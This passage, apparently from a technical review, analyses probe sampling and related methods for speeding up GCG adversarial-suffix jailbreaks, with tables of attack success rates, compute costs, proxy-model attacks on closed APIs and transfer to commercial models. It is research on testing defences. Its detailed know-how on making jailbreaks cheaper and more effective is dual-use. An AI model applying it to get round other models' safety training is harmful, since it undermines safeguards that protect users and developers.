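| **32 (B/16)** | **85** | **2.60** |
| 128 (B/4) | 86 | 3.41 |
| 256 (B/2) | 85 | 5.61 |
| 512 (B) | 87 | 9.58 |
| Plain GCG | 66 | 9.16 |

When k = B, the probe set contains all 512 candidates, so the target model scores every one and the algorithm picks the one with the lowest target loss. The draft model still ranks the candidates, but its ranking can't change the outcome because the target model has already scored everything in the filtered set. This is plain GCG with some wasted work, which fits the time of 9.58 seconds. The ASR should therefore have been about 66%, but it was 87%.

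The argument assumes that the algorithm draws the probe set without replacement, as the code sketch in the paper's appendix does, so no candidate appears twice. If the experiments drew with replacement, a probe set of 512 would contain about 324 different candidates, and the filtered set would add some of the rest. The search would then differ from plain GCG, though probably not by enough to explain 21 points.

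A gap of 21 points is about 3.6 standard errors, so chance is also an unlikely explanation. Perhaps the two programs differ in some way that the paper doesn't mention. The high ASR persists when screening has no effect on the search, so randomness from screening can't be the cause.

The low success rates at the top of the table are also puzzling. Zhao and colleagues attribute them to inaccurate agreement scores, which is reasonable for a correlation computed from eight candidates. But every constant α they tried did better than 64%, and a constant α doesn't use the agreement score. A noisy agreement score might be worse than none, or the 64% might partly be bad luck.

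Results from other methods give little support to the idea that randomness helps. Tan and colleagues built T-GCG, a version of GCG that chooses both its replacement tokens and its next suffix at random, favoring better options. On Llama-3.2-1B, the attack success rate rose from 68.7% to 73.6% when measured by refusal matching, but fell from 39.9% to 37.8% when judged by GPT-4o. Both changes are within the variation between seeds. With more randomness in the choice of the next suffix, the two rates fell to 66.9% and 31.8%.

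Zhao and colleagues also added probe sampling to three other prompt-search methods, which became faster with almost no change in attack success or accuracy. AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm. One version became 2.3 times faster, with its ASR going from 56.2% to 55.9%, and another became 2.5 times faster, with its ASR going from 60.8% to 62.1%. AutoPrompt became 1.8 times faster on two language tasks and lost less than a point of accuracy on each. APE, which uses a language model to write instructions for a task, became 1.8 to 3.0 times faster on three benchmarks, with accuracy up by 1.1 points on one and down by 0.9 on the other two.

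For the held-out requests, the k = B run may be a better baseline than plain GCG, which had an ASR of 66%, because the k = B run presumably used the same program as the other probe sampling runs. Compared with it, a probe set of 32 is still 3.7 times faster, but its ASR is no longer higher and is practically the same, at 85% versus 87%.

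## Probe sampling among other ways to improve GCG

Probe sampling reduces the computation needed for GCG's loss check without changing the rest of the algorithm. Other researchers have changed which replacements GCG proposes, how many tokens it changes at once, or how it divides up its iterations. Most of these changes could be combined with probe sampling because they affect different parts of the loop.

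### Earlier screening with a proxy model

Screening candidates with a second model is slightly older than probe sampling, which first appeared in March 2024. Two papers from February 2024 use this screening to attack closed models, where the attacker pays for every query.

In *PAL*, Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024) use an open proxy model to choose which candidates to try on a closed model. The proxy computes the gradient and ranks 128 candidates by its own loss, and the attack sends only the best 32 to the closed model. They estimated that a full GCG run, which makes up to 256,000 queries, would cost $18 on GPT-3.5-Turbo. Their attack found a successful jailbreak for $0.88 on average.

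*Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic et al., 2024) drops the gradient and uses the proxy's loss to choose among random token changes. A later revision describes an attack on a version of GPT-3.5 in which Mistral 7B scored 8,192 candidates at a time and OpenAI's model scored only 32. The attack got GPT-3.5 to output 79.6% of a set of harmful strings exactly, at a cost of at most ten cents per target, although 28% needed no search because the starting prompt already worked.

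Neither design would save computation if the target were an open model of similar size to the proxy. Running 8,192 candidates through a seven-billion-parameter proxy takes 16 times as much compute as the 512 target passes of plain GCG. The extra computation is worthwhile only if running it locally is cheap compared with API fees.

Both attacks also forward a fixed number of candidates, without checking how well the two models agree. The new parts of probe sampling are therefore the very small draft model and the agreement score, α. The draft model is probably more important, since holding α constant saved about as much time as measuring it. Zhao and colleagues name speculative decoding, rather than these attacks, as the closest earlier work.

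### Better proposals

Several methods try to give the loss check better candidates to choose from. Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, introduced MAC, which replaces the current gradient with a running average:

g ← μg + (1 − μ)gₜ

Here gₜ is the new gradient, and μ sets how much weight the older gradients keep. With μ = 0, this is plain GCG. The averaging adds almost no computation and should make the proposals less erratic.

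On single requests, the ASR on Vicuna rose only from 75.0% to at most 76.6%, which is within the variation between runs. With one suffix for 20 requests, it rose from 38.1% to 48.6%. Each update there uses the gradient for only one request, so the average also carries over information from the others. But even this larger gain is uncertain, because results varied widely across the five runs, with standard deviations of 9 points for GCG and 15 for MAC. Zhang and Wei ran only 20 iterations, so their results provide little evidence about the end of a long search.

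Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, changed how GCG ranks replacement tokens. Replacing a token moves its embedding by some vector Δ, and GCG's estimate of the resulting drop in loss is

−g · Δ = |g| |Δ| cos θ

where g is now the gradient with respect to the embedding and θ is the angle between Δ and the direction of steepest descent. A token can therefore rank high just because its embedding is far away, even if it lies in a poor direction. Long moves are also where a linear estimate is least reliable. TAO-Attack first keeps the tokens with the best direction and only then favours longer steps.

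On Llama 2, this change raised the ASR from 55% to 65% and cut the average number of iterations from 702 to 620. All the rates in that test are multiples of 5%, which suggests that it used about 20 requests, so the gain may be two more successful attacks. Most of TAO-Attack's advantage came from a different loss function, which brought the ASR to 100%.

*Faster-GCG* (2024) also works on the proposals, and outperformed GCG by 3.7% on average in its own tests.

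### Larger steps and different search patterns

GCG changes one token per iteration. *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Jia, Pang and colleagues, 2024) merges the changes from the seven best single-token candidates one after another, so one iteration can change several tokens. The loss must then be checked for each merged candidate, because changes that help separately may not help together. On Llama 2, merging alone raised the ASR from 54% to 72% and cut the average number of iterations from 510 to 418.

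A better starting point reduced the number of iterations far more. When Jia and colleagues began each search with a suffix that had worked on another request, the average fell to 64 and the ASR rose to 68%. That average presumably excludes the search for the first suffix, but an attacker has to do that search only once.

ACG, which the company Haize Labs introduced in 2024, also changes several tokens per step. Its announcement advertised an attack 38 times faster.

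Mask-GCG, from 2025, shortens the suffix instead. It learns which positions matter and prunes the others, which leaves fewer tokens to optimise and process.

Another option is to divide the search's iterations differently. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) runs ten short searches of 30 iterations each, then continues the four most promising suffixes for 50 more iterations each. The total is still the usual 500 iterations, but a bad early choice can no longer spoil the whole search. On Llama 2, GCG's ASR rose from 43.7% to 78.7%, and its average ASR on seven other models, including two closed ones, rose from 52.5% to 69.7%.

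They also report that the search time fell from 471 to 195 minutes. This is hard to understand, since both versions make 500 updates with the same number of candidates. They attribute it to moving computation from depth to breadth, but that alone wouldn't reduce the computation per update. The paper also seems unfinished, because the standard deviations in one appendix table are labeled as placeholders in the caption.

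### What could be combined with probe sampling

Probe sampling needs only a batch of candidates and a loss that both models can compute. It should therefore work with MAC's averaged gradient, TAO-Attack's token ranking, a shorter suffix or a better starting point. It could also run inside every iteration of the short searches of Xiao and colleagues.

Some combinations would save less than the separate results suggest. Merging candidates takes seven extra target-model passes, which is negligible compared with 512 but adds about a tenth to the 67 that remain after screening. Better proposals could also make screening harder, because the draft model would have to distinguish good candidates from slightly better ones, and α is a poor indicator of whether it can.

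The size of the candidate set also matters. Xiao and colleagues use 128 candidates, so the standard rule k = B/16 gives a probe set of eight. That size had the lowest ASR in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. A user would have to either enlarge the probe set, and lose some of the speedup, or fix the size of the filtered set in advance.

TAO-Attack's full loss is a harder case because it includes terms for the target model's own refusals and other unwanted replies. A draft model can compute the probability of these replies, but it may rank candidates very differently from the target model that wrote them.

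### Use beyond GCG

Probe sampling also speeds up AutoPrompt, APE and AutoDAN because they, too, generate many candidate prompts and score them with a model. For APE, the changes in accuracy were small in absolute terms but large compared with what APE itself achieves.

On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, APE's instructions raised Vicuna's accuracy from 45.6% to 48.2%, but only to 47.3% with probe sampling. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, they raised it from 38.6% to 40.8%, but only to 39.9% with probe sampling. Probe sampling therefore lost more than a third of APE's gain on both tests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it more than doubled the gain, from 0.9 to 2.0 points. Differences this small may be mostly noise, so these results are better evidence that probe sampling speeds up APE than that it preserves quality.

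Probe sampling made AutoPrompt only slightly less effective. On SICK-E, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, AutoPrompt raised accuracy by 19.9 points, and adding probe sampling reduced that gain by 0.4 points. It may have helped that the draft model, RoBERTa-base, was the smaller version of the target model, RoBERTa-large.

### An independent jailbreak test

Jia and colleagues included probe sampling among the baselines for their attack. They used 50 AdvBench requests and judged responses more strictly than Zhao and colleagues did. A response counted as a success only if it passed refusal matching, then a check by GPT-3.5, then a manual check.

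| Target model | GCG: ASR (%) | Probe sampling: ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 98 | 100 |
| Guanaco-7B | 98 | 100 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 54 | 56 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 92 | 94 |

Each difference is a single request out of 50. The results support the claim that probe sampling doesn't weaken the attack, but they give little support to the 12-point improvement that Zhao and colleagues found on Llama 2. MAC had the same four scores as probe sampling. Jia and colleagues don't report how long probe sampling took, so their results can't be used to check the speedup.

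Xu and colleagues list the same figures for every baseline the two papers share, although they describe a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo. They probably took the numbers from the earlier paper, so their table shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

### A comparison at equal compute

*Claudini* (2026) offers a broader comparison, with 33 existing methods on five models of two to eight billion parameters. Each attack had to make the model output ten random tokens, using a suffix of 15 tokens and 10¹⁷ FLOPs. The score is the loss on targets set aside for the evaluation, and lower is better. The table gives the results for the methods discussed here and for I-GCG, which modifies the gradient computation and did best. (Jia and colleagues use the same name for their full attack, but it is a different method.)

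| Method | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 2 | Gemma | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG, best version | 4.05 | 3.41 | 4.38 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 3.23 |
| TAO-Attack (ranking only) | 5.16 | 3.84 | 2.93 | 1.51 | 2.88 | 3.26 |
| I-GCG | 4.04 | 3.69 | 4.89 | 2.05 | 2.44 | 3.43 |
| MAC | 6.18 | 3.42 | 4.54 | 1.94 | 3.17 | 3.85 |
| Merged candidates (Jia and colleagues) | 6.58 | 3.56 | 4.23 | 1.87 | 3.17 | 3.88 |
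| **Probe sampling** | **6.68** | **4.12** | **4.82** | **1.92** | **2.96** | **4.10** |
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| Mask-GCG (without pruning) | 6.40 | 3.79 | 12.34 | 2.00 | 3.56 | 5.62 |
| ACG | 9.73 | 6.30 | 6.69 | 3.84 | 5.58 | 6.43 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 | 3.26 |

Probe sampling had a lower mean loss than GCG (4.10 vs. 4.43). Nearly all of the difference comes from Qwen and Llama 3. The two methods practically tied on Llama 2, the model used for the headline 5.6-times speedup, and probe sampling did slightly worse on Gemma 2.

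On all five models, the results for each method also varied by more than the gap between the methods. On Qwen, the standard deviation was 1.7 for probe sampling and 1.9 for GCG, about twice that gap. The difference could still be real, since averages over many targets are more precise than single results, but a small difference is hard to confirm with this much variation.

ACG and *Faster-GCG* both did much worse than plain GCG, although the papers introducing them reported favourable results. The task may explain this as much as the methods do.

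#### Why a cheaper iteration gains so little here

Zhao and colleagues fixed the number of iterations and measured the time saved. *Claudini* fixes the total compute, so using less compute per iteration helps only by allowing more iterations.

By the FLOPs formula given earlier, the budget allows at most about 285,000 forward passes through a seven-billion-parameter model on this task, enough for roughly 550 iterations of plain GCG. Probe sampling could run about 3,600 iterations with GPT-2 as the draft model and the standard settings.

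But later iterations usually reduce the loss less than early ones, because changes that still improve the suffix become rare. Each screened iteration may also make less progress than a full one, since the draft model sometimes discards the best candidate. A search with six times as many iterations can therefore end with only a slightly lower loss.

Plain GCG can also run more iterations with the same compute by drawing fewer candidates. If the candidates' losses follow a normal distribution, the lowest loss among 512 candidates would be about 3.0 standard deviations below the mean. The lowest among 67 random candidates would be about 2.4 below, for about a seventh of the compute. Probe sampling has to do better than this random selection to justify the draft model. Plain GCG with about 70 candidates would therefore be a useful baseline, and harder to beat than GCG with 512.

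#### What tuning changes

*Claudini* also compares methods with tuned settings, which it found through an automatic search of 100 configurations per method on Qwen. Tuning lowered GCG's mean loss from 4.43 to 3.26, an improvement of 1.17, compared with 0.33 from switching to probe sampling. GCG improved on all five models, including the four not used for tuning.

Probe sampling was not tuned, because that would also have required a sweep over draft models. Its 4.10 is therefore not comparable with tuned GCG's 3.26. The choice of draft model strongly affected Zhao and colleagues' results, so tuning may improve probe sampling considerably.

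#### Why this is not a jailbreak test

The targets are random tokens and there is no harmful request, so the model has nothing to refuse. The experiment measures how well each method minimises a loss, without having to judge replies. No method can benefit from a phrase that happens to work well against safety training.

For the same reason, the losses don't translate into attack success rates. *Claudini* leaves out or adapts many components of other methods that were designed for jailbreaks, and warns that a low rank in its comparison doesn't mean a method is weak. Probe sampling needed no such changes, but its draft model may have had a harder task than usual. GPT-2 can predict "Sure, here is how to do TASK" much as a larger model would, but the two models' predictions for random tokens may have little in common.

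One side experiment shows how easily others can adopt probe sampling. An AI agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to improve on GCG, with internet access but no other attack to start from. It found probe sampling online and downloaded Qwen2.5-0.5B to use as the draft model for Qwen2.5-7B. Developers of speculative decoding also recommend drafting with a smaller model from the same family. Running 512 candidates through the draft model takes about as much compute as 37 passes through the target, so most of the saving would remain.

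### Open weights and the testing of defences

Zhao and colleagues list the restriction to open-source models as a main limitation, although developers can also run the attack on their own closed models. Even with a draft model, the attack needs the target's weights, because GCG still computes its gradient on the target model and needs exact losses for the surviving candidates.

Proxy attacks such as those of Sitawarin and Hayase don't need the target model's gradient, but they still need its API to return token probabilities. OpenAI restricted access to these probabilities in March 2024, which, according to Hayase and colleagues, made their approach significantly more expensive.

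The other route is to find a suffix on an open model and hope that it transfers to a closed one. Xu and colleagues optimised a GCG suffix on Vicuna and tried it on four closed models. It worked on 30% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 4% with Gemini 1.5, and none with GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini 2. All of these models are now old. Probe sampling lets an attacker produce more suffixes to try, but it doesn't make any one of them more likely to transfer.

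The restriction matters less for developers. Recent work uses GCG-type attacks mainly to test whether a defence holds when the attacker has full access. In *Claudini*, the best existing method with tuned settings succeeded in 82% of attempts against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist malicious instructions hidden in the data it processes. The best existing method reached 48% against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that screens messages for unsafe content.

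*Claudini* argues that a defence should be tested against attacks adapted to it, because fixed benchmarks overstate robustness. It proposes automated attack research as the minimum standard for such tests, and asks researchers to compare new attacks with tuned baselines. By that standard, a low ASR from GCG or probe sampling at default settings is weak evidence that a model is safe.

Adapting an attack means running it many times, so a search that takes less compute could help most there. The potential saving also grows with the size of the target. For a 70-billion-parameter model, 512 passes through GPT-2 take less compute than one target pass, and 512 passes through a seven-billion-parameter draft model would take about as much as 51 target passes. Testers could then use a draft model much closer to the target. Zhao and colleagues tried GCG only on seven-billion-parameter targets, so it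 is still unclear how well this works on larger ones.
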